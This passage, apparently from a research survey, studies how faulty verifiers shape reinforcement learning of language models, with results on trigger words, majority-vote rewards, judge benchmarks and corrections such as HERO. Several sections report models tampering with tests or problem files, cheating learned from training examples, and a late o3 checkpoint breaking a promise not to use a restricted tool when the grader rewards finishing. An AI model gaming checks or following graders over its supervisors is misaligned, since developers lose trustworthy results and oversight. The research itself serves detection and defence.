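The instruction-tuned model never wrote "python", so the verifier that rewarded the word made no mistakes and training went normally. Some triggers are hard for a model to learn to produce. When the verifier accepted any answer within a certain length range, the false-positive rate mostly stayed below 30% and training was only delayed. The exception was a range around 300 tokens, which is close to the length at which answers settle in ideal training.

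The trigger must also yield more reward than solving the problems. When the verifier accepted answers containing "python" only half of the time, the policy didn't exploit the word, and training was nearly ideal. When the verifier accepted them 80% of the time, the Qwen policy began to collapse but started to recover after about 100 steps. This makes sense if the policy ends up with whichever approach yields more reward, because writing "python" yielded 0.8 on average, while a well-trained policy can get about 0.85 by solving the problems.

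False negatives are usually easier to avoid, because the policy can stop doing whatever triggers them and still answer correctly. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both then learned arithmetic. But if a verifier rejects every answer in a subject area, the policy has no way to earn a reward there and learns nothing in that area.

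Errors can also interact. When the verifier both rejected English and rewarded "Certainly", Qwen switched to Chinese and so stopped writing "Certainly". Qwen's training was only delayed, but OLMo's collapsed.

### How often an oracle had to step in

Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the flawed verifier with the oracle at regular intervals. For errors that normally cause a plateau, using the oracle on one step in ten brought accuracy close to the ideal level, though more slowly. With "python", the same schedule only slowed the collapse, and the oracle had to supply the reward on every second step to prevent it.

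In most cases, the policy kept writing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work. The flawed verifier then accepted every attempt, so all its advantages were zero and only the oracle's steps changed the weights. This explains why occasional checks were enough for "Certainly", which does not interfere with the arithmetic. The protection disappears if the developer stops using the oracle, because the flawed verifier would no longer penalise a wrong answer.

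A developer may be able to afford an expensive oracle for 10% of training, but rarely for 50%, and usually can't tell before training which share a verifier will need.

### When honest work seldom pays

A policy gains most from a trigger when it has few other ways to earn a reward. If it already solves a problem 90% of the time, a guaranteed reward adds little, but if it solves the problem only 2% of the time, the trigger earns 50 times as much on average as trying to solve it. Both the judges that accepted empty answers and the PRM that rewarded a single opening sentence did their damage on problems that were difficult for the policy.

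The problem is more serious if the policy can alter the check itself, as coding agents sometimes can when the tests are stored alongside their work. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Wu and colleagues in which small models had this access. The policy's early efforts to interfere with the check failed and it went back to solving problems, so a developer might have concluded that the danger had passed. Later efforts succeeded, most readily when honest rewards were scarce. By the end, Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, was interfering with the check in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the programming problems.

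### Cheating inherited from training data

Most developers fine-tune a model on worked examples, often written by a stronger model, before starting reinforcement learning. If some of those examples contain cheating, the policy can learn the trick from them without having to discover it during reinforcement learning.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a number game. The model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and a test program checks the result. The model can also pass by editing the problem file or the test file. Training rewards a passed test and correct formatting, while the researchers separately check whether the expression solves the original problem.

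Researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer. As is common practice, they kept only the solutions that passed the test. This removed honest failures but kept the solutions that passed by cheating, which were fewer than 200 of the remaining 15,599 examples (1.2%).

Two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning without first being shown how. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned the other six on a few examples of cheating and repeated the reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B then cheated in 80% to 90% of attempts at their peak, and their honest performance got worse. Two smaller models cheated in less than 20% of attempts, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever did.

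The examples also influenced how the models cheated. When the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B cheated, it nearly always tampered with the test. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone always changed the problem instead.

To test whether the resistant models had seen too few bad examples, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on sets of 2,000 examples with different shares of cheating. When 5% of the examples showed cheating, one Qwen model later cheated about 19% of the time and another about 40%, compared with 45% to 52% for larger shares. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% with every share, though more slowly with 5%.

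That result for Llama came from only 100 bad examples, 5% of a set of 2,000. The original set contained more bad examples, yet the same model had cheated in less than 20% of attempts after training on it. The share of bad examples seems to matter more than their number. The original set's more than 15,000 honest solutions may also have reduced cheating by making the model better at the game, which would have left it with less to gain from cheating.

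*Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same game with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and human demonstrations, 10% of which cheated. With plain RLVR, the model quickly learned to exploit the test. VARL, which combines the reward with the demonstrations, came close to the accuracy of training on the true reward and led to very little cheating, though the paper cautions that this isn't guaranteed.

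### Rewards from a majority vote

Some methods have no answer key, so they treat the most common answer in a group of attempts as correct and reward every attempt that gives it. This makes the reward's errors systematic, because a wrong answer earns the reward whenever it is the most common one.

Gupta and Joshi report that in one such experiment, the majority answer was right on only 37% of problems at the start, yet 92% of the rewards were right. Wrong answers tend to differ from each other, so when the majority answer is wrong, most other wrong answers don't match it and correctly get a zero. When the majority answer is right, every reward is right, so the figures imply that about 87% of the rewards were right on problems where the majority answer was wrong.

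Even when most rewards are right, as with that 87%, training can still make a wrong answer more probable. Suppose the right answer is 7 and eight attempts give 12, 12, 7, 15, 18, 20, 21 and 30. The most common answer is 12, so both attempts that gave it earn the reward and the one right attempt doesn't. Five of the eight rewards are right, but $J$ is $0 - 2/7 \approx -0.29$, and training makes 12 more probable. The same happens whenever the most common answer is wrong. Once all eight attempts give 12, they all earn the full reward, so the reward can't correct the mistake.

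Whether majority-vote training helps overall depends on the balance between problems where the majority is right and problems where it is wrong. On small sets of problems, the gains can be large. This training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, though the model may have seen these problems before. Results are much worse on full-sized training sets. In a comparison of several rewards that a model derives from its own outputs, all eventually led to collapse, by roughly step 1,000 even in the most stable settings. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the training reward kept rising. In another experiment, the accuracy of the attempts fell from 44.0% to 2.4%.

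A policy can also lose the ability to solve some problems without its average accuracy falling. In another study, across three models, training made 21.6% of problems unsolvable for the policy and only 0.7% newly solvable, while accuracy on a single try stayed level or rose. The policy probably became more consistent on problems where it already favoured the right answer, and stopped finding right answers on problems where they had been rare.

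A small amount of outside checking can help a lot. When researchers required a Lean proof of the majority answer, one model averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when it was trained on the answer key. In another experiment, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

### Effects beyond the task

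Learning to trigger one verifier's errors may also change how a policy behaves on other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues found that models that learned to cheat in the number game also cheated on HumanEval, by writing programs tailored to the visible tests.

According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), two studies found that training on open reward hacking made models behave worse on prompts unlike those in training. One was by Anthropic researchers (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025). *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* found some of the same effect outside a company's production training. A 7-billion-parameter Olmo model that had learned about the hacks from synthetic documents was among the worst affected. Models that learned about the hacks from the prompt gave more extreme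 examples of bad behaviour, but some of the models trained on documents misbehaved more often.

One possible explanation is that the model learns a general habit of doing whatever the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this *reward-seeking*. It differs from reward hacking because a model can hack a reward by repeating a trick without any notion of a grader, and a reward-seeking model may behave perfectly as long as the grader rewards good behaviour. In one of their examples, a user asks for an odd number, but the prompt also contains a stray block of data describing a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answers 4.

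Telling a model what the grader wants is not a reliable test, since a capable model may recognise the test and behave accordingly. The researchers instead changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on invented articles and textbooks. One copy of the model read that the grader rewards a certain behaviour and that the developer wants the opposite. Another copy read the reverse. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the grader gap as

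$$\text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $\text{rate}_f$ is how often the model shows behaviour $f$, $G_f$ means that the grader rewards it, and $D_{\neg f}$ means that the developer wants the opposite. A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero, and one that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 points.

They applied this to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then finds that it can't finish the task without it:

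| Checkpoint | Breaks its promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks it if the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise nearly 87% of the time before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewards finishing the task therefore had little effect, but the model behaved very differently after learning that the grader rewards honesty. This suggests that it already acted as if finishing was what counted.

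The gap also grew during training in tests of coding style, such as whether the model writes loops the way the grader or the user prefers, although the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. Gaps between other pairs of authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. Reward hacking seems to increase the gap too. It was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for a version that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack. The gap changed far less in a similarly trained version of Kimi K2.5.

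None of this shows how a released model would behave after safety training. Such training might only teach a reward-seeking model what graders currently want. Penalising the model's written reasoning would not rule this out, because a model can act on a belief about the grader without mentioning it.

The trend may not hold for all models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. This was a project for a training course, and Olmo 3 differs from o3 in many ways, so it doesn't refute the original result. But o3's checkpoints aren't public, so outsiders can practically test the claim only on open models.

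The variety of the training tasks may be one factor in whether a model learns narrow shortcuts or reward-seeking, the general habit of working out what the grader checks. Suppose training covers 100 kinds of task, each with its own shortcut. Each shortcut gets reinforced on only 1% of the tasks, while reward-seeking can get reinforced on all of them, so it could come to dominate even if it is much rarer at the start. *Physics of RL* shows this in a toy model. The rarer reward-seeking is before training, the more varied the tasks have to be for it to dominate, and the boundary is roughly a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. If the toy model is right, adding new kinds of task would make narrow shortcuts less rewarding but reward-seeking more rewarding.

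*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Arguments about these pressures have mostly been qualitative, and the framework is meant to test them with measurements. If developers knew which pressures favour misaligned traits, they could change the part of training that causes them.

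## Measuring and correcting a reward signal

Before a training run, a developer usually knows how often a verifier is right on a fixed set of labelled attempts. Training a policy with each candidate verifier would be a better test, but it takes far more compute. How well accuracy on the fixed set predicts a verifier's usefulness in training depends on which attempts the set contains and how training uses the scores.

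### What verifier benchmarks measure

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 1,000 questions, drawn from 41 datasets, with one right and one wrong response. The verifier receives the question, the reference answer and one response, and has to decide whether the response matches the reference. At least two people labelled every response. A second set, VerifyBench-Hard, has 1,000 responses on which five strong LLM judges split three to two.

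| Verifier | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0% | 33.9% |
| Math-Verify (rules) | 67.0% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 51.5% |
| xVerify-8B | 92.0% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 72.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.8% | 84.3% |

These figures depend heavily on the mix of items. In the hard set, 71% of the responses are wrong, so a verifier that rejected everything would score 71%, almost as much as GPT-4o. This helps explain why Math-Verify, which rejects too many correct answers, does better on the hard set than on the ordinary one. Its score on the ordinary set is only 67% mostly because it does little better than guessing on multiple-choice and text answers, while it scores 85.6% on numerical answers.

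A different benchmark, also called *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), has about 4,000 difficult questions in maths and the sciences. Verifiers trained for the task, such as xVerify, were the most accurate but rejected some correct answers written in unusual forms. General models recognised more of these answers but also risked accepting more wrong ones. Results depended on whether the verifier read the extracted answer or the whole response.

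A verifier's error rates can differ greatly between test sets. The 2% false-positive rate that Gupta and Joshi report for the maths reward model AceMath-7B-RM comes from a test in which the wrong answers were made by corrupting right ones. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) tested the same model on real responses to problems whose answers are hard to check. At a threshold that accepted 62% of the right answers, about the same share as in the first test, the model also accepted 18% of the wrong ones.

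### From accuracy to training results

Yan and colleagues also used several of these verifiers as rewards to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. The experiment had only four judges, so the threshold could be anywhere between those two figures.

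Random errors would not fully explain the harm. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong responses, Youden's index is $J = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$, so a judge with 81% accuracy has a $J$ of 0.62. Random errors at that rate should only have slowed the policy's learning, but the policy got worse. The weak judges probably made systematic errors, or made more errors on the policy's responses than on the benchmark's.

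Above that level, extra accuracy can add very little. xVerify is far more accurate than Math-Verify, but Gupta and Joshi report that using it as the reward improved the policy by only 0.8 points. One likely reason is that a policy can learn to write answers in a form Math-Verify's rules can parse, which leaves fewer mistakes for a better verifier to prevent. They also cite a judge that checks responses against a list of requirements. It was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard benchmark but trained better policies.

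### Twelve judges for the same rubrics

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, studied this on two sets of tasks with rubrics, the medical conversations in HealthBench and the legal and financial questions in PRBench. They screened 52 models as judges and chose 12 to train Qwen3 policies of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO.

Three frontier models served as references: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They checked one criterion per call, while the training judges checked up to three. The researchers measured how often each training judge agreed with the references on a fixed set of responses, then had the references score the trained policies on other tasks. These are some of the results on the hard part of HealthBench, with policy scores out of 100:

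| Training judge | Agreement with references | Score, 8B policy | Score, 1.7B policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 34 | 26 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 81% | 28 | 21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 34 | 27 |
| Grok 4.20 | 78% | 32 | – |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 8 | 6 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 29 | 19 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 21 | 3 |
| (Untrained policy) | – | 16 | 8 |

Agreement with the references did identify the worst judge for the small policy, LFM2 24B, which agreed about half the time. Within 40 steps, the 1.7-billion-parameter policy trained with it went from writing about 800 tokens per response to about one. But agreement did not identify Qwen3 8B as a bad judge, and training with it left policies of all three sizes worse than before. Plesner and colleagues didn't find the cause. During screening, Qwen3 8B had returned no verdict on 8% of the criteria, the highest share among the twelve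 judges, though that may be a coincidence.

Cheap judges did well in 18 comparisons for the 8-billion-parameter policy. The comparisons covered three subjects, two levels of difficulty and three reference judges. If Gemma 4 26B had always been chosen, the policy would have scored an average of 1.0 point lower than with the best available judge. Choosing the cheapest judge with at least 80% agreement would have widened the average gap to 2.7 points. On the mixed HealthBench tasks, that choice would have left a gap of 6.2 points and achieved less than half of the possible improvement.

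The 1.0-point figure is optimistic, because the researchers picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing how well its policies did. The 80% requirement also contributed almost nothing. Taking the cheapest judge regardless of agreement would have cost 2.8 points, and taking the judge that ranked highest on a combined measure of agreement would have cost 2.4. (The cheapest judge was typically gpt-oss-20b, which is fairly accurate, so this wouldn't hold in a pool where the cheapest model is poor.)

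Grading 1,000 HealthBench tasks cost $133 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B. Most of the difference comes from the price per token. At those rates, grading the 96,000 attempts in a 100-step run would cost about $12,800 with Opus and about $43 with Gemma.

However, nobody trained a policy with a reference judge, so the experiment can't show how much a policy would gain from training with a more expensive judge. It also lacked controlled repeats, so small differences may be noise. More fundamentally, the reference judges scored the policies on the same kind of rubric as the training judges. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a panel of frontier models preferred the untrained policy when it judged without the rubric, and this experiment could not have detected such a loss. On PRBench, the average response at least doubled in length, to nearly the 5,000-token limit, and by the end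 of training the limit cut off between 35% and 96% of responses.

### Why agreement predicts so little

GRPO uses only the differences between the scores in a group. Suppose four attempts deserve scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. One judge gives them 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, perhaps because it wrongly credits all four with the same criterion. Every score is 0.2 too high, but the advantages are correct because the differences haven't changed. Another judge scores the first three correctly but gives the last attempt 0.2. Its average error is smaller (0.15 against 0.2), but the best attempt now has an advantage of −0.90 instead of +1.34, so training would discourage it. A benchmark that counts correct scores would still favour the second judge, because it gets three right and the first gets none.

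Plesner and colleagues tested how much of the variation in policy scores each measure of agreement explained. When they left out the failed Qwen3 8B judge, accuracy explained about 65% of the variation associated with the choice of judge. When they included it and looked only at the largest policy, no single measure explained more than about 10%.

The responses also change during training, and a judge without reference answers can miss more mistakes as the model writing them gets stronger. Gupta and Joshi add that one such judge rejected 49% of right answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. Its average error rate over all problems is therefore a poor guide to its error rate on the ones a policy is still learning to solve. They caution that nobody has directly measured how the error rates of verifiers with a reference answer change during reinforcement learning.

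### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows how often a verifier errs, simple arithmetic can remove the average effect of random errors. Gupta and Joshi describe two corrections by Cai and colleagues, from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards* (2025). The *backward* correction replaces the observed reward $\tilde r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - f_+}{J}$$

where $f_+$ is the false-positive rate. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, $J$ is 0.7, so an accepted attempt gets 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. A right attempt then earns 1 on average and a wrong one earns 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. But the correction needs both error rates, and it magnifies the noise when $J$ is small. At $J = 0.1$, one mistaken verdict changes the reward by 10.

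The *forward* correction needs only the false-negative rate, $f_-$. In its simplest form, it weights each attempt's gradient by

$$w = \begin{cases} f_- & \text{if the verifier accepts} \\ -(1-f_-) & \text{if the verifier rejects} \end{cases}$$

In the same example, accepted attempts get a weight of +0.2 and rejected ones get −0.8. A right attempt has an average weight of $0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0$, and a wrong one has an average weight of −0.7. On average, training therefore lowers the probability of wrong attempts and applies no direct push to right ones, which moves the policy in the same direction as correct rewards would. A developer can estimate $f_-$ during training by having a small model recheck about 10% of the rule-based checker's rejections.

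Both formulas only shift or rescale the reward, so GRPO's normalisation would cancel them. The methods therefore apply the correction after that step.

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) explain in *Noise-corrected GRPO* when a correction is worthwhile. Under a KL penalty, how much random errors lower final accuracy depends on the penalty's weight. By their formula, with a weight of 1, a policy that starts at 20% accuracy and is trained with the error rates above would settle at about 50%, compared with 68% for a perfect verifier. With a weight of 0.1, it would reach practically 100% in both cases, and the errors would mainly slow its learning.

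Correcting a reward signal improves scores more when its errors are artificial than when they are real. Gupta and Joshi report that when the added false negatives depended on the answer's format, training with Cai and colleagues' forward correction gave a score of 31.2, compared with 20.4 without it. With real verifiers, Cai and colleagues' corrections gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of existing reward models from data and gained up to 6.7 points on maths and 1.5 on code.

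Neither method suits systematic errors. The forward correction failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong labels, even with the true error rates. Nobody has tested either method against a false positive that the policy can learn to trigger, and the formula gives little reason to expect either to work. In the earlier example of a verifier that accepts any answer containing "Certainly", the false-positive rate rises from 2% to 100% during training. An estimate made at the start would soon be wrong, and an up-to-date one would make the backward correction divide by a $J$ close to zero.

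### Rechecking only the rejections

TinyV is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that rechecks answers that a rule-based checker rejects. According to Gupta and Joshi, it improved the trained policy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. Huang and colleagues built a similar combination of a rule-based checker and an off-the-shelf model, which added 25.7% to the training time.

A small model that rechecks answers rejected by the rules can accept wrong answers as well as right ones. Suppose the rules accept 86% of right answers and no wrong ones, and the small model accepts 62% of the right answers they reject. The share of right answers accepted rises to 94.7%, but $J$ improves only if the small model accepts fewer than 8.7% of the wrong answers. TinyV's false-positive rate is unreported, so its effect on $J$ is unknown.

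The remedy, which uses a second model, was tested on naturally occurring false negatives, where maths checkers reject correct answers. It can make training worse if the policy can exploit a weakness in the second model, as happened in Huang and colleagues' run with the fine-tuned verifier. Other developers instead retrain the judge on text that fooled it, or add another model to check the judge's reasons.

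### Ranking attempts within the rule's verdict

Tao and colleagues combine a rule-based checker with a reward model that gives graded scores. Their method, HERO, first divides each group into the attempts that the rules accept and those they reject. It then sets the reward by where the attempt's score falls between the lowest and highest scores in its part of the group:

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha u & \text{if the rules reject} \\ (1-\beta) + 2\beta u & \text{if the rules accept} \end{cases}$$

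Here $u$ is 0 for the lowest score and 1 for the highest. With $\alpha = \beta = 0.05$, rejected attempts get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones get rewards between 0.95 and 1.05. A rejected attempt therefore can't get a higher reward than an accepted one, whatever the reward model's scores. HERO also gives more weight to problems on which the reward model's scores vary widely.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 2,000 problems at a time, using AceMath-7B-RM as the reward model:

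| Training problems | Reward | Accuracy, easy-to-check tests | Accuracy, hard-to-check tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to check | Rules | 58.3% | 57.1% |
| Easy to check | Reward model | 56.4% | 54.6% |
| Easy to check | HERO | 62.0% | 66.3% |
| Hard to check | Rules | 47.4% | 54.2% |
| Hard to check | Reward model | 55.1% | 53.7% |
| Hard to check | HERO | 56.8% | 56.5% |

HERO scored highest in every setting, and it also had the highest average score with a weaker 8-billion-parameter model. When the policy was trained on hard-to-check problems with the rule-based reward, the rules gave so little usable signal that it did slightly worse on the easy-to-check tests than before training (47.4% against 48.2%). HERO requires an extra pass through a 7-billion-parameter model for each attempt.

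Most of the benefit seems to come from ranking the rejected attempts. When training on easy-to-check problems, giving graded scores only to rejected attempts raised accuracy on the hard-to-check tests from 62.2% to 68.4%, while giving them only to accepted attempts raised it to 65.2%. Ranking rejected attempts probably helps because some may be correct answers that the rules missed, and because a group with no accepted attempts would otherwise produce no update.

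When the rules reject every attempt in a group, the narrow range offers less protection than it appears to. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so rewards between −0.05 and 0.05 produce advantages as large as rewards between 0 and 1. The reward model alone then determines the update, much as the process reward model does in VeriGate. Tao and colleagues tested HERO on missed answers and uninformative groups, but not on a reward model with a known exploit.

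### Repairing tests and labels

Some reward errors are easier to fix in the verifier itself. Gupta and Joshi report that checking 16 sampled programs per MBPP task was enough to predict which test suites would reward wrong code in training. Repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the false positives. The benefit to the policy is less clear, since training on the original tests had barely lowered its accuracy.

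New tests need checking too, as Rajan's faulty automatic repairs showed. A version of the repair process that ran the tests before accepting a repair fixed 9 of 11 hackable tasks for a total of $3.60. For agents that use tools, Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that tightening the environment cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the share of tasks the agents completed. The benchmark tested finished models, so it doesn't show whether a policy in training would find other exploits.

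Correcting wrong answer keys was the only remedy that worked in Zhu and Kang's experiments. Repairing the data also worked when a policy was learning to cheat from worked examples. After Khalifa and colleagues kept only the examples that truly solved the problem, the policy no longer learned to cheat from them. However, an audit can only fix the faults that the people running it look for, and a more reliable check requires more resources.

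### Catching hacking during a run

Developers can also watch for hacking during training. The methods for rubric rewards described earlier include an agent that reads the training logs and a measure of how closely the policy's answers follow the rubric. For coding agents, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian tested a language model as a detector in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments* (2026). Gupta and Joshi report that letting the detector compare ten attempts at once raised its average F1 score from 0.45 to 0.63, where 1 is perfect. But it scored only 0.0 to 0.4 on hacks that had to be recognised from the meaning of the code.

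In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), Wu and Tang compare the policy's internal activations on pairs of contrasting sentences to find a direction associated with taking shortcuts. During training, they reduce the advantage of attempts that score high in that direction. In the experiment where Phi-4-mini learned to interfere with its own tests, this lowered the interference rate from 99.9% to 24.9% and raised the share of problems solved from 1.2% to 12.0%. Suppressing the same direction only when the model generated text left the interference rate at 72.3%.

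The method needs access to the model's weights, and the test covered one exploit. A detector that affects the advantage is also part of the reward, so a policy could in principle learn to evade it. Occasional checks by a reliable oracle avoid this problem, but in Egashira and colleagues' hardest case the oracle had to supply the reward on every second step.

### What a training report should contain

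Gupta and Joshi found that studies rarely describe their verifiers well enough for others to reproduce the errors. They recommend reporting the following:

| Subject | What to report |
| --- | --- |
| Verifier | Version and settings, including how it extracts answers, and the grader used for the final evaluation |
| Errors | Both error rates on the policy's own outputs, at the start and end of training; whether errors are random or systematic; results of deliberate attacks; how often the verifier returns no valid verdict |
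| Training | An oracle's reward beside the training reward; the final and the best checkpoint; success in one try and in several; variation between runs |
| Evaluation | More than one model family; comparison runs with random and format-only rewards; benchmarks newer than the model; results by problem and category |
| Rewards without an answer key | The share of rewards that are right, as well as the share of labels |
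| Data | Audited labels, worked examples filtered by a trusted check, and published verdicts and code |

Fuller reporting would have changed how earlier results looked. Answer-extraction settings alone can shift MATH scores by up to 10 points. Reporting only the best checkpoint hid the collapse in Huang and colleagues' run. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* gives detailed judge settings and prices, but it measures agreement only on fixed responses and trains only Qwen3 models.

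Reporting both error rates also avoids a dispute about which one to reduce. Gupta and Joshi note that some researchers advise developers to prioritise precision, the share of accepted attempts that are correct, while others advise maximising $J$. Under Rad and colleagues' formula, the better choice depends on how often the policy already solves the problems.

The survey's main warning about remedies is that researchers have tested nearly all of them against only one kind of error. None has been shown to handle random errors, systematic errors and exploitable false positives together. Only seven of the 58 studies tried a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. Nearly all the models were from the Qwen family, few had more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Gupta and Joshi found audits of verifiers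 for long AI-agent tasks, but no studies that used such verifiers in training.
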